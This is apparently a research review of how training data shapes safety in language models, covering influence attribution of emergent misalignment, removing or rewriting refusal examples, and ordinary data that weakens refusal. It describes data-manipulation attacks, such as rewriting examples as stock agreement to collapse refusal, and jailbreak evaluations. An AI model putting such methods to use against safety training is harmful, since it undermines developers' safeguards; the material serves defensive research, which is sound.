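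Paulo and colleagues could not fully explain what makes an example influential. The top examples tended to be overconfident and plainly wrong, like the advice about typewriting. Many of the lowest-ranked examples were only unhelpful, such as one recommending a beginner's course to a software engineer with 14 years of experience. But these qualities correlated only moderately with influence, and selecting examples by them changed the model's behavior less than selecting by influence. An example's length and how poorly the model predicted it were of little or no use.

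### A gradient of importance

These results could still have come from small groups of powerful and weak examples, with a large middle group of similar influence. To test this, Paulo and colleagues sorted the examples by influence, divided them into ten equal groups of about 590, and trained a separate model on each group.

The rate of misaligned answers generally rose with the influence of the group of examples used for training, including in the middle of the ranking, though not at every step. Compared with training on a random tenth of the examples, training on the most influential tenth raised the rate by 20 percentage points, and training on the least influential tenth lowered it by 20. The researchers therefore see importance as varying gradually, with no sharp line between examples that matter and those that don't.

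The highest-ranked examples are also sufficient, but not necessary, to produce most of the misalignment. The top 1 percent contains only 59 examples. One pass through them was too little training to make the model substantially misaligned, but repeating them until the model had received as many updates as it would from the full set produced most of the misalignment. Yet removing the top 20 percent, about 1,180 examples, lowered the rate of misaligned answers only from 45 to 40 percent. An investigator who trained a model on the 59 examples alone might therefore wrongly conclude that deleting them would fix the problem.

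The choice of 59 examples mattered, since the bottom 1 percent, repeated just as many times, barely increased misalignment. But a random 5 percent in a single pass produced slightly more misalignment than the full set, so a few hundred examples didn't have to be specially chosen.

### When half of the data is harmless

Kowal and colleagues found a larger effect, but their experiment was less suited to showing that some harmful examples matter more than others. Models trained on only the 10 to 20 percent of examples with the highest influence scores could become substantially more "evil" than models trained on the full mixture. With insecure code, a model trained on the full mixture scored close to 1 on a scale from 0 to 100, and a model trained on the selected examples scored about ten times as high.

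However, half of each full mixture was harmless. A method that only separated harmful from harmless examples would therefore produce a far more harmful selection, even if every harmful example had the same effect. To show that the top-ranked examples were especially powerful, the researchers would need to compare them with a random sample of the same size from the harmful half. Paulo and colleagues avoided this problem in their main experiments by using only bad advice.

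Kowal and colleagues also tried removing groups of examples that shared a topic or theme. This worked better with Concept Influence, their method for scoring examples against a trait, than with standard influence functions. Removing groups may be a more realistic way to look for the causes of a behavior, since a theme can have a large effect even when no single example stands out.

They then used an ordinary set of conversations, about 2 to 3 percent of them toxic. Fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on all of it raised the model's "evil" score from about 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100. When they trained on only the 5 percent that their fastest method ranked as safest, the score was 0.8, and the model followed instructions just as well. Both scores are very low, so this experiment is better evidence of how little data the model needed to become useful than of which examples made it harmful.

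### Do models agree on which examples matter?

Rankings of training examples by influence carry over only partly from a small model to later models, so a developer can't fully rely on a list of the most influential examples made with the small model.

Paulo and colleagues repeated their experiment with ten models from the Qwen and Llama families. All of them became misaligned after training on bad advice, and in every one, removing the most influential 20 percent of the examples led to less misalignment than removing the least influential 20 percent. But the most influential examples often differed between models. For advice about cars, the correlation between two models' rankings was usually between 0.3 and 0.6. For career and educational advice, it was sometimes negative. Rankings from two training runs of the same model had a correlation of 0.75 to 0.85, so randomness in training explains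 only part of the difference between models.

Retraining led to the same conclusion. When the researchers filtered Olmo's data using another model's scores, the effect was usually in the right direction but smaller than with Olmo's own scores. Using scores from a model in the same family did not reliably help. In the Qwen 2.5 family, the 14-billion-parameter model's ranking of the data had about half the effect on some other sizes that their own rankings had. Even when one model's ranking worked well for another, the second model's ranking did not necessarily work well for the first.

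*From Reweighting to Rewriting* found more agreement within a model family. It ranked 64,000 fine-tuning examples by their influence on abstention, which means declining to answer questions that have no known answer or rest on a false assumption. Two OLMo 2 models, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, shared 41.5 percent of their top 1,600 examples. Two random selections of that size would share about 2.5 percent, so the agreement is strong, but more than half of each model's list was missing from the other's.

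Some examples should even strengthen abstention in one model and weaken it in another, according to their scores. Between 12.5 and 15.2 percent of the examples at the bottom of Gemma 3's ranking were at the top of the other models' rankings. The researchers suggest that differences in pretraining data may be one reason. Even so, when they used the smallest model's ranking to choose which examples to rewrite for the other three, it generally worked much better than choosing at random.

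If influence depends this much on the model, whether a training example is decisive depends on both the example and what the model had already learned. A list of important safety examples made for one model could therefore be a poor guide to its successor.

### From harmful behavior to refusal

The retraining experiments by Paulo and colleagues and by Kowal and colleagues concern harmful behavior, so they do not show how unevenly safety examples contribute to refusal. There are reasons to expect influence to be spread differently for refusal.

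Refusals usually vary less than bad advice. Bad career advice can take many forms, but many refusals share the same opening and explanation. If most safety examples push a model's weights in nearly the same direction, their influence should be spread more evenly, and removing the top-ranked examples should have little more effect than removing random ones. That would fit the deletion result for refusal in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*.

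Other widely taught behaviors seem to resist filtering as well. In *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee (2026) used many standard attribution methods to identify the training examples behind behaviors that Olmo models acquire in supervised fine-tuning, such as using bold text, presenting both sides of an issue, and telling users that their feelings are valid. Removing those examples often had very little effect. Refusal is probably more like these behaviors than like emergent misalignment, because developers teach it through many examples scattered across a large, mixed dataset. But filtering may fail because the remaining examples teach the same behavior, because the model learned it before fine-tuning, or because the attribution scores are wrong.

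A well-trained chat model refuses nearly all plainly worded harmful requests, so small differences between safety examples may not show up until the refusal rate drops. In the experiments on bad advice, by contrast, the rate of misaligned answers was about 45 percent and could rise or fall substantially. Disguised requests, which models refuse less reliably, would make a more sensitive test of refusal.

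Still, examples that look alike can differ in influence. Every bad-advice example was a short, wrong answer to a question about careers, and WildGuard classified all of them as harmful, yet their effects varied widely. Refusals that look interchangeable to a reader could also vary in influence, especially if some respond to disguised requests or cover rare harms.

Influence scores alone cannot show how unevenly influence is spread, partly because the ranking of examples depends on how researchers calculate the scores. When Habibi and colleagues scored 200 training pairs for their effect on refusal, they tried dividing each score by the size of the pair's gradient, so that pairs with large gradients would not dominate. The new scores had a correlation of −0.80 with the original ones, so the ranking was largely reversed. They kept the original scores because the adjustment also reversed the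 order they expected between refusals and helpful answers. A heavy tail in the refusal scores would therefore be hard to interpret without retraining the model.

The closest comparison for refusal suggests smaller differences. Li, Yu and colleagues found that the best and worst selections of 1,200 safety examples, each about 5 percent of the full data, led to attack success rates only about 4 percentage points apart. That is a tenth of the gap that Paulo and colleagues found between their own selections of 5 percent. But Li, Yu and colleagues chose examples by topic rather than by estimated influence, so they may have missed the most and least effective refusals. A fairer comparison would be to sort a large set of safety examples by influence and train a model on each tenth, but nobody seems to have done this.

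## What happens when safety examples are removed or rewritten before training?

Removing all the safety examples from the training data makes a model much less safe. But removing 2.5 percent of the data, chosen for its estimated influence on refusal, had no larger effect than removing a random 2.5 percent. So models depend on their safety data as a group, but none of these experiments found a small subset that was essential. Rewriting 2.5 percent of the data so that the assistant agrees to every request weakens refusal a lot, though most of that effect also appears when the rewritten examples are chosen at random.

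### Removing all the safety data

In 2024, Tülu 3's developers fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 base model on their full training mixture, then trained another copy on the mixture without its three safety datasets. Those datasets supplied about 12 percent of the prompts. Most were harmful requests, some of them disguised, or harmless requests that resembled harmful ones. About 11,000 were other requests that a model shouldn't simply go along with, such as questions with missing information.

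Without the three datasets, the model's average on six safety tests fell from 93.1 to 74.7. Its average on the other 11 tests hardly changed, and the developers concluded that the safety data was largely independent of the rest of the mixture.

The score of 74.7 is only slightly below the 75.2 that Meta's own chat version of the same base model scored on the same tests. One likely reason it isn't lower is that the developers removed certain datasets but didn't filter refusals out of the rest. The mixture still contained 100,000 real conversations between users and GPT-4, and GPT-4 probably refused some of those users' requests.

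Zahraei and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2026 with a much broader filter. They used a language model to flag any response in the Tülu 3 data that showed signs of safety behavior, including refusals, warnings, disclaimers, ethical reasoning and suggestions of a safer alternative. They kept an example only if the model classified it with high confidence as unrelated to safety. They then duplicated randomly chosen examples from the remainder to restore the dataset to its original size, so that the filtered and unfiltered models trained for equally long. They filtered the preference pairs as well as the fine-tuning examples.

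| Experiment | Safety score, full data | Safety score, safety examples removed | Other skills, full data | Other skills, safety examples removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3's developers, supervised fine-tuning | 93.1 | 74.7 | 57.1 | 56.5 |
| Zahraei and colleagues, supervised fine-tuning | 88.2 | 49.6 | 67.4 | 59.5 |
| Zahraei and colleagues, preference tuning | 80.1 | 48.4 | 64.3 | 59.1 |

The two teams used different sets of tests, so the scores are comparable only within a row. Still, the safety score fell by 38.6 points with the broad filter and by 18.4 points when only the dedicated datasets were missing. The larger drop with the broad filter suggests that refusals and warnings scattered through ordinary conversations contribute a good deal to safety. If so, the 12 percent figure understates how much of the Tülu 3 mixture is safety data.

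The broad filter also hurt other skills, which seems to contradict the developers' conclusion, but the way the filter worked may explain the damage. Good answers to medical questions often include a warning, so the filter would have discarded them along with the refusals. It also discarded uncertain cases, and the removed examples were replaced with repeats, which added no variety. Zahraei and colleagues did not train a comparison model with the same number of examples removed at random, so we can't tell how much of the damage came from losing safety content and how much from losing variety. The missing comparison matters less for the safety score, because random removal is unlikely to lower it by nearly 40 points.

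### What is left without safety data

A safety score of about 50 is an average over several tests, so it does not mean that the model refuses half of all harmful requests. Such averages often include tests on which refusal makes little difference. *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, for example, used a related set of tests from the Allen Institute for AI. When a model was trained to agree to requests, its scores for refusing harmful requests collapsed, but its scores on a test of social bias and a test of hazardous knowledge changed by only about one point. Part of the remaining 50 points could therefore be unrelated to refusal.

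Some refusal probably survived the filtering. The base models that Kissane and colleagues tested refused about half of a set of harmful requests before any chat training, and Zhao and colleagues found that fine-tuning on general examples alone could make a model safer. Llama 3.1 may have learned to decline some requests from its pretraining text, and ordinary assistant training may have brought out that behavior. The filter may also have missed some safety examples. Running the same test on the base model before fine-tuning would help separate these explanations. If it already scored near 50, missed examples could explain little of the fine-tuned model's score.

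Preference tuning on the filtered pairs, which contained no safety data, barely changed the remaining score, which went from 49.6 to 48.4.

Removing the safety data had a smaller effect on honesty. Zahraei and colleagues had found that safety-trained models summarize a document less faithfully when it contradicts their beliefs. For documents with unsafe or socially sensitive claims, the difference in faithfulness after preference tuning was 40.4 percentage points with the full data and 32.9 points with the safety data removed, so the safety examples account for some of this dishonesty but not most of it.

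Changing what the preference data rewarded had a larger effect. Zahraei and colleagues replaced the usual preference data with 1,119 pairs in which the better response was a faithful summary. The difference across all kinds of documents was then 10.7 points, compared with 21.6 points for a model trained on the usual data. The researchers did not test whether the new model still refused harmful requests. Part of the improvement may have come from leaving out the usual pairs, because the difference was only about 6 points before preference tuning.

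### Removing a selected tenth or quarter

Removing every safety example shows whether a model needs them as a group, but researchers have to remove some and keep the rest to learn whether it needs particular ones. Rosser and Lee came closer to doing this, using a small-scale copy of Olmo 3's fine-tuning.

They started from the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model as it was after mid-training. They trained an adapter, a small set of additional weights, rather than adjusting all the model's weights. The training data was about 25,000 examples, a 1 percent sample of the fine-tuning data for Olmo 3's reasoning model, with each category in its original proportion.

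Rosser and Lee then chose seven behaviors that the fine-tuned model showed more than the mid-trained one did. One was refusing potentially harmful requests and trying to redirect the user. The others were using bold text, presenting both sides of an issue, mentioning ethical theories, leaning politically liberal, favoring the Chinese government's positions, and telling users that their feelings are valid. For each behavior, they wrote 100 test questions and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 score the answers.

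They used several attribution methods to rank all 25,000 examples by their contribution to each behavior. They removed the top 10 percent, trained a new adapter on the rest, and compared it with an adapter trained after removing the same number of examples at random. They repeated this with the top 25 percent.

Targeted removal clearly reduced only refusal, even though developers teach refusal through many scattered examples. For the other six behaviors, it generally worked no better than random removal. One filtered model mentioned ethical theories less often, but it scored like the mid-trained model on every behavior, so its fine-tuning had probably gone badly.

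In the most striking failure, removing 2,500 examples chosen for validating feelings did not reduce how often the model told users that their feelings were valid. Only about 0.2 percent of the fine-tuning examples, or roughly 50, contained the word "valid" together with a word such as "feelings" or "concern". A behavior may therefore not depend on its obvious examples, even when the fine-tuning data contains very few of them.

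Rosser and Lee also trained an adapter on coding problems alone. The model still leaned liberal and presented both sides of issues, although nothing in a coding problem obviously teaches either. They suspect the model had learned a general assistant character in mid-training, and that almost any fine-tuning brings out the whole character. But bold text and validation were weaker after coding-only training, and refusal did not increase.

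Adding the 25 percent of examples ranked highest for refusal to the coding problems restored refusal, to a higher level than in the model trained with only the top 10 percent removed. The selected examples were therefore enough to produce refusal in a model otherwise trained only on code. But a quarter of the dataset is more than 6,000 examples, so this result gives little indication of how few would have been enough.

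Another test suggested that the model learned this kind of refusal in fine-tuning. Rosser and Lee made the mid-trained model begin its reasoning with "Okay," as it often did when it took a question seriously. This was enough to make it behave like the fine-tuned model on several behaviors, but it did not increase refusal.

That seems to conflict with the finding by Wang, Dravid and colleagues that the base version of the same Olmo model refused more than half of the unsafe prompts in XSTest. But the two teams measured different things. Rosser and Lee's scoring also looked for attempts to redirect the user, and their mid-trained model's responses often strayed from the question. Only 14.5 percent of its responses across all the behaviors counted as usable answers from an assistant. The model may already have tended to decline harmful requests, and fine-tuning may have taught it to do so consistently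 and to offer an alternative.

These results may not generalize far. An adapter trained on 1 percent of the data is a poor substitute for the fully trained model, and only 49 percent of its responses were usable, compared with 98 percent for the published Olmo 3 reasoning model. All the experiments used one model family, and Rosser and Lee picked the behaviors by hand. Training on the full dataset would also include about 100 times as many safety examples, so the model's refusals might be harder to remove by filtering the data.

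### Finding the right examples

A behavior could also persist after examples are removed because the attribution methods picked the wrong ones. Rosser and Lee tested this with a dataset in which they knew which examples caused the behavior. They combined 6,000 examples of risky financial advice, which make models broadly harmful, with 6,000 ordinary conversations. They then used each method to select 6,000 examples to remove. After retraining, they asked each model eight questions, 100 times per question, and counted the misaligned answers.

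| Removal method | Harmful examples among the 6,000 removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| No removal | 0 | 18.7% |
| Random choice | 3,019 | 13.9% |
| Influence functions (EK-FAC) | 4,249 | 12.2% |
| Change in activations | 4,058 | 6.1% |
| Probe | 4,583 | 2.7% |
| Language model reading each example | 5,837 | 0.0% |
| Known labels | 6,000 | 0.0% |

The language model did almost as well as someone who knew the answer, and the probe also removed most of the problem. Influence functions, by far the most elaborate of these methods, did only slightly better than random removal. In the main experiment, the language model and the probe also reduced refusal the most, and the probe took much less compute to run.

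The language model probably did so well because bad financial advice is easy to recognize by reading. Half the data was harmful, as in the experiments by Kowal and colleagues, so the test was easier than finding refusals among 25,000 mostly unrelated examples.

In the table, influence functions removed 191 more harmful examples than the activation-based method, yet training on the remaining data produced about twice as many misaligned answers. The two methods must have left different harmful examples behind, and perhaps the ones influence functions missed had stronger effects. That would fit the finding by Paulo and colleagues that bad examples differ widely in their effects. But training also varies from run to run, so one pair of results can't settle whether this is the reason.

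The methods worked on this mixture, so poor selection alone probably doesn't explain why they failed on most of the other behaviors. Rosser and Lee also tried editing the data for the most easily recognized behavior, the use of bold text. They removed the bold markers from the training documents, but the model used bold just as often. This result may depend on which documents are edited, since a reader who tried a quick replication found that the model used bold less.

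### Rewriting responses instead of deleting them

Researchers can also keep an example and rewrite its response. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* compares rewriting with deletion by applying both to the same examples.

The researchers fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 base model on 64,000 examples from the Tülu 3 mixture. They used influence functions to score each example for its effect on refusals of 300 harmful prompts that were not in the training data. They selected the 1,600 highest-scoring examples, which should strengthen refusal, and the 1,600 lowest-scoring, which should weaken it. For comparison, they also chose examples at random. Each selection was 2.5 percent of the data.

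They changed each selection in four ways, each time retraining from the same base model with the data in the same order. They deleted the examples, doubled their weight in training, replaced each response with one of 100 stock refusals, or replaced it with one of 20 stock statements of agreement, such as "Absolutely, I am fully ready to comply with your request." Both kinds of replacement left the requests unchanged.

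The table shows the average score on five tests of harmful and disguised requests, where 100 is the safest score. With the data unchanged, the average was 80.5.

| Change to 1,600 examples | Highest-scoring examples | Lowest-scoring examples | Random examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted | 79.2 | 79.8 | 77.2 |
| Given double weight | 78.6 | 80.0 | 79.9 |
| Rewritten as refusals | 84.9 | 81.8 | 79.7 |
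| Rewritten as agreement | 45.5 | 54.9 | 54.9 |

Deleting the 1,600 examples thought to have done most to teach refusal lowered the average safety score by 1.3 points, while deleting random examples lowered it by 3.3. Doubling the weight of the selected examples also lowered the score slightly, although it was expected to make the model safer. These differences are small and could easily be due to chance, and they give no evidence that refusal depended on the selected examples.

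Rewriting those examples as agreement lowered the average by 35 points, while deleting them did almost no harm. Both changes remove the original responses from the training data, so nearly all of the damage from rewriting must have come from the new responses.

Rewriting a random 1,600 examples as agreement lowered the average by about 26 points, nearly three-quarters of the drop from rewriting the highest-scoring examples. If safety examples made up about 12 percent of the 64,000, as they do in the whole mixture, only about 190 of the random examples would have been safety examples. Most of the rest would have been ordinary requests, such as math problems, with a promise to comply in place of an answer. The model seems to have learned a general habit of agreeing that carried over to harmful requests.

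Careful selection made the attack stronger but wasn't essential. The lowest-scoring examples worked no better than random ones. Someone who wanted to weaken refusal this way would need to edit the training data, but wouldn't need to know which examples taught refusal.

Selection mattered more for strengthening refusal. Rewriting random examples as refusals barely changed the average, while rewriting the highest-scoring ones raised it by 4.4 points. The researchers warn that this also increased over-refusal, citing a drop in the XSTest score from 51.6 to 25.2. But the evidence for that is mixed. The score on a separate set of harmless requests rose from 64.4 to 76.4, and XSTest fell to the same 25.2 when the examples were rewritten to teach agreement instead, which should have made over-refusal less likely.

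Most of the paper is about abstention, or declining to answer unanswerable questions. The researchers tested this in four models and found the same contrast between deletion and rewriting. For abstention, the choice of which examples to rewrite clearly mattered. The OLMo 2 model abstained on 46.9 percent of unanswerable questions after ordinary training. Rewriting random examples as abstentions raised this to 50.2 percent, while rewriting the highest-scoring examples raised it to 59.7 percent and rewriting the lowest-scoring ones raised it to 63.3 percent.

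The examples suggest why even the low-scoring ones were useful. One high-scoring example asked for the social security number of Alice from *Alice in Wonderland*, and the assistant declined to give one for a fictional character. One low-scoring example asked whether two obscure pieces of music were similar "or not something you know", and the assistant confidently compared them. Rewriting that response to admit ignorance turns a bad training example into a good one, on the kind of question where admitting ignorance matters. Influence scores may therefore be better at finding requests where a different response would change the model than at finding responses that are essential for training.

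When the researchers rewrote 800, 1,600 or 3,200 examples, the effect on abstention generally grew with the number of examples. Deleting examples had no consistent effect at any of these sizes, and sometimes moved abstention in the wrong direction. The researchers did not report the same comparison for refusal. They also focused the refusal experiments on the early part of fine-tuning, while the safety score was still rising, so the effects after a full training run could be different.

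### Why the deletion results differ

Rosser and Lee reduced refusal by removing selected examples, but *From Reweighting to Rewriting* reports no such reduction. The two teams removed very different shares of the safety data, which may explain why their results differ.

About 4 percent of the fine-tuning data for Olmo 3's smaller reasoning model comes from safety datasets, so Rosser and Lee's sample of 25,000 probably contained about 1,000 safety examples. Even in their smaller removal, they deleted 2,500 examples. A method that was good at recognizing refusals could therefore have removed every safety example in the sample, along with about 1,500 other examples.

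The 64,000 Tülu 3 examples probably included about 7,500 from safety datasets. Deleting 1,600 examples would have left at least 5,900 safety examples, even if all the deleted ones came from those datasets. A few hundred safety examples are often enough to make a model refuse plainly harmful requests, so there is little reason to expect refusal to disappear while thousands remain.

On this reading, the two results are what we would expect if the safety examples are redundant. Deleting a fifth of a large set of interchangeable refusals should change nothing, but deleting nearly all of them should destroy the behavior. Rosser and Lee's experiment was probably closer to removing all the safety data than to removing an influential few, so their result belongs with the large drops that Zahraei and colleagues and Tülu 3's developers found.

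The selection methods also differed. Influence functions did poorly on Rosser and Lee's mixture of good and bad advice, so the 1,600 examples chosen for deletion from the Tülu 3 data may not have been the most important ones. The ranking was still somewhat informative, since rewriting the highest-scoring examples as agreement did 9.4 points more damage than rewriting random ones. A better method might find a more important set of 1,600, but we would still need to explain why the thousands of remaining safety examples could not make up for losing them.

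Differences between the models and tests may also have affected the results. Rosser and Lee trained an adapter on a model that had already been through mid-training. They measured refusal together with redirection, while the OLMo 2 researchers used standard tests of harmful requests. An adapter that had only just learned to refuse might lose the behavior more easily than a fully fine-tuned model.

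### Removing some safety examples but not others

None of these studies tested whether some safety examples matter much more than others. Rosser and Lee compared removing selected examples with removing random examples from the whole dataset. If 4 percent of the data is safety data, 2,500 random examples would include only about 100 safety examples, while a good selection could include all 1,000. Removing the selected examples would then reduce safe behavior more, even if every safety example were equally important.

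To test whether refusal depends on a few examples, researchers would have to compare the effect of removing the most influential safety examples with that of removing the same number at random. They could remove 1, 10, 50 and 90 percent of the safety data each way, retraining several times at each level. If refusal depended on a small core, removing the most influential 1 or 10 percent would reduce it sharply, while removing a random 10 percent would not. If the examples were interchangeable, both kinds of removal would have little effect until almost none were left.

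The ranking could come from a probe, influence functions, or the feature-based method of Habibi and colleagues. Trying more than one would be worthwhile, because a failure with a single ranking could mean only that the ranking was poor.

The tests would also have to report each kind of harm separately and include disguised requests. These studies report refusal only as an average over many requests or over several whole tests. Deleting 2.5 percent of the data had no effect on average refusal, which is good evidence that the selected examples were not necessary for refusal in general, but weak evidence about rare harms that only a few examples cover.

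Cost is probably one reason for the gap. Rosser and Lee found that retraining took more time and money than any method of scoring the examples, even with a small adapter. Still, many research groups could afford an experiment on their scale. It would take 40 short runs to test four removal sizes and two ways of choosing what to remove from about 1,000 safety examples, with five runs for each combination.

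## Can a small share of ordinary training data weaken safety?

A small share of ordinary training data can weaken safety, though in the two best-documented cases the share was about 8 percent (about 30,000 examples) and about 20 percent (about 188,000 examples). Developers had included those examples to make their models more useful. When researchers retrained the models without them, the models resisted harmful requests better and lost little or none of their general ability.

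### A model that became less safe during preference tuning

OLMo 2, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, lost some of its safety during preference tuning. In Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026), Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri compared published versions of the 7-billion-parameter model from just before and just after preference tuning. Both refused to write a message spreading false information about a competitor. When the request ended with "(no more than 50 words)", the earlier version still refused every time, but the later one complied 95 percent of the time.

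The same thing happened across 120 requests from real chatbot users that each combined something harmful with an instruction about length, tone or format. The effect was stronger in the 32-billion-parameter model.

To find the cause, Xiao and Aranguri collected 150 requests that the earlier version refused and the later one answered. They used the model's activations to build a probe for the difference between the two versions' responses. They then ranked all 378,000 preference pairs by how closely the difference between the better and worse response matched the probe. In each of the five top-ranked pairs, the response marked as better complied with a crude, explicit or insulting request that the other response refused. One request was for a poem mocking a public figure's appearance.

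These labels came from GPT-4o's grades, not from human judgments. Several language models from a pool of 20 answered each prompt, and GPT-4o graded the answers. The answer with the highest grade was labeled the better response, and one picked at random from the rest was labeled the worse. If the grading rewarded following instructions, a lively answer would often have scored higher than a refusal.

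Xiao and Aranguri suspect that many of the top-ranked pairs are mislabeled, but some of the labels are debatable, since a rude poem isn't dangerous and refusing to write one may be overcautious. The dataset also contained pairs that rewarded refusals, including a refusal to criticize a children's TV show sarcastically. More seriously, training on pairs like the top-ranked ones seems to have made the model more willing to write disinformation.

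Xiao and Aranguri changed the preference data in three ways and repeated the preference tuning each time.

| Change to the preference data | Reduction in harmful responses |
|---|---|
| Remove the 30,000 top-ranked pairs | 63% |
| Swap the better and worse labels on those pairs | 78% |
| Remove every pair with a response from any of four chosen models | 84% |

The 30,000 pairs were about 8 percent of the data. Removing them had no noticeable effect on math or instruction following, though over-refusal rose slightly. Swapping their labels worked better, probably because the pairs then trained the model to refuse rather than comply, but it slightly lowered the math score.

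The change in the last row probably removed far more data than the first change. If all 20 models contributed equally, about 37 percent of the pairs would include a response from at least one of the four models it targeted. Different ranking methods also picked out different sets of four. The last row may therefore overstate how much of the trouble came from those four models.

Other models besides OLMo 2 have this problem. Goodfire's *predictive data debugging* reports that preference tuning on Dolci, a set of about 260,000 preference pairs for later Olmo models, improved general performance but made models less robust to certain harmful requests. Tuning on the Tülu 3 preference data had the same effects.

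### Safety loss in the Tülu 3 data

Supervised fine-tuning examples can weaken safety too. *Follow the Gradient* searched Tülu 3's fine-tuning data for examples that push a model toward unsafe answers. The researchers took 43,469 unsafe responses from an existing dataset and used a small Qwen model's gradients to find training examples that would change the model much as training on those responses would. They removed the most similar 20 percent, about 188,000 examples, and named the remaining data SafeTulu.

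They fine-tuned four models on SafeTulu and on the full data. For comparison, they also fine-tuned the models on two other versions of the data, one with a random 20 percent removed and one without the 20 percent that a language model rated least safe. The table shows the success rate, averaged over three training runs, of an automated attack that adds an optimized string of characters to each harmful request.

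| Model | Full data | Random 20% removed | 20% removed by language model | SafeTulu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 47.7% | 52.0% | 47.3% | 37.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 38.0% | 40.0% | 39.0% | 30.3% |
| Olmo 2 1B | 48.3% | 48.0% | 46.3% | 41.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.7% | 9.7% | 8.7% | 7.0% |

Training on SafeTulu lowered the attack success rate in every model. The paper's headline reduction of up to 22 percent is the relative drop for Qwen, equal to 10.7 percentage points. Random removal helped the three small models little or not at all. In the 8-billion-parameter model, random removal produced 2.0 of the 4.7 points of improvement, so careful selection explains only part of that gain. A second attack, which builds up to the harmful request gradually over a conversation, succeeded 3 to 7 points less often after training on SafeTulu.

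The models remained about as useful as before. The largest model's accuracy on grade-school math fell from 68.5 to 67.5 percent, and its score on a broad knowledge test rose from 29.3 to 31.6 percent. Over-refusal fell slightly in three models and rose by 1.6 points in the fourth, so the models did not become safer just by refusing more of everything.

The harm extended beyond a small core of examples. With the 1-billion-parameter Llama model, removing the top 5 percent, or about 47,000 examples, lowered the attack success rate from 38.0 to 35.0 percent. Removing 20 percent lowered it to 30.3 percent. When 40 percent were removed, the rate rose to 39.0 percent, probably because the filter had begun to remove examples that support safety.

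The filter had already removed about 40 percent of the examples from two of Tülu 3's safety datasets, WildJailbreak and WildGuardMix, yet models trained on the resulting dataset, SafeTulu, were still safer. Tens of thousands of safety examples remained, so the loss may have mattered little if many examples were redundant. The filter may also have removed the less useful ones. In the one pair of refusals the paper prints, the removed response is a single sentence, while the one that was kept also suggests a legal alternative. Some of the removed examples may not have been refusals, because WildJailbreak includes harmless requests with helpful answers.

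Most of the removed data had no obvious connection to safety. The removed examples were more likely than the rest to contain a failed attempt to run code, a simple request for a Python function, or a word problem solved by plain arithmetic. The researchers suggest that direct examples, which give users what they asked for with little elaboration, may reinforce a habit of immediate compliance. Length alone does not explain the pattern, since the removed examples were clearly shorter in only 6 of the 11 major subsets of the data. The researchers stress that these patterns are only correlations. One test would be to remove only the failed code runs, retrain, and see whether the attack success rate drops.

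### Harmless requests that a model refuses at first

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Offset Learning*, tested more directly whether harmless examples can teach compliance. They used harmless requests that a chat model tends to refuse by mistake, each paired with an ordinary helpful answer. One request asked how two kinds of malicious software differ. Training on such examples teaches the model to answer where it would have refused, and it may then refuse less in general.

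After training on 1,000 of these examples, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model failed to refuse 94 percent of harmful requests, compared with 4 percent after training on 1,000 ordinary instructions. The 94 percent overstates the damage because it counts any response without a stock refusal phrase. When another model rated the responses from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (explicit help with harm), the average rose only from 1.04 to 2.47, compared with 4.74 after training on openly harmful examples.

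Training on requests that the model initially refused did not always have this effect. Some other sets contained requests that the model refused almost every time, yet training on them barely changed how it handled harmful requests. Wang, Hu and colleagues think the model had learned to ignore a superficial feature of those requests instead of becoming less inclined to refuse.

They then varied the share of these examples in a training set of 1,000, filling the rest with ordinary instructions.

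| Share of the 1,000 examples | Harmful requests not refused | Average harmfulness (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4% | 1.04 |
| 10% | 11% | 1.33 |
| 30% | 15% | 1.42 |
| 50% | 15% | 1.40 |
| 70% | 30% | 1.48 |
| 90% | 72% | 2.27 |
| 100% | 94% | 2.47 |

When these examples were a small share of the training data, their effects on safety were small or unstable. At intermediate shares, the model sometimes became much less safe partway through training and then partly recovered. The damage was large and lasting only when the examples made up most of the data.

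An ordinary dataset is unlikely to contain that many by accident. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model refused 34 percent of the requests in this set before training, compared with 2 and 8 percent in two other datasets of mostly harmless examples.

Developers do add similar examples on purpose to reduce over-refusal. When Li, Yu and colleagues did this, their Llama model answered harmful requests only slightly more often, probably because half of the data consisted of refusals, which showed the model what to decline. Wang, Hu and colleagues used data with no refusals.

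### What content filters miss

Developers usually screen training data with a moderation classifier that flags harmful text. Llama Guard, a widely used classifier, flagged none of the examples in *Safety Offset Learning*. *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering* (2025) found that fine-tuning datasets often contain harmless-looking examples that weaken safety. Its method finds them using activations from the model's most safety-sensitive layers, and removing those examples reduced the damage from fine-tuning.

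Attribution methods often compare each training example with a few known unsafe ones. *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution with Denoised Representation* points out that neutral words weaken this comparison, because they make up most of even an unsafe text and make it resemble many harmless ones. The paper's method reduces the effect of those words, and it found jailbreaks and gender-biased examples better than leading methods, most of which rely on moderation classifiers.

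Finding unsafe examples is useful only if removing them makes the model safer. *DATE-LM* (2025), a benchmark for attribution methods, removed the 30 examples that each method ranked as most unsafe and retrained the model. Removing the examples chosen by a gradient method improved safety more than removing those chosen by the WildGuard classifier. Thirty examples don't usually matter this much, but the benchmark's datasets contain deliberately planted unsafe examples, so those 30 may have caused much of the model's unsafe behavior.

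Attribution has a less consistent advantage with ordinary data. Xiao and Aranguri also ranked the OLMo 2 pairs with a gradient method and with GPT-5-mini, which compared how toxic the two responses were. Their probe worked best when they removed 30,000 pairs, but the other two methods did better when they removed the smallest number they tried. The probe cost about $30 for the whole dataset, compared with $320 for the gradient method and $500 for GPT-5-mini.

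In the *Follow the Gradient* experiments, removing either 5 or 10 percent of the data with the gradient filter gave an attack success rate only 1.3 points lower than removing the same share with the language model that read each example. At 20 percent, the gradient filter was still improving safety, but filtering with the language model no longer helped.

*Safety Offset Learning* suggests another check. Before fine-tuning a chat model, a developer could send it the requests in the new training data and count how many it refuses. If the model refuses a third of requests that look harmless, the developer has reason to inspect the data more closely. The check would raise some false alarms, because several of the datasets with the highest refusal rates did little damage. It would also flag data that a developer had added to reduce over-refusal.

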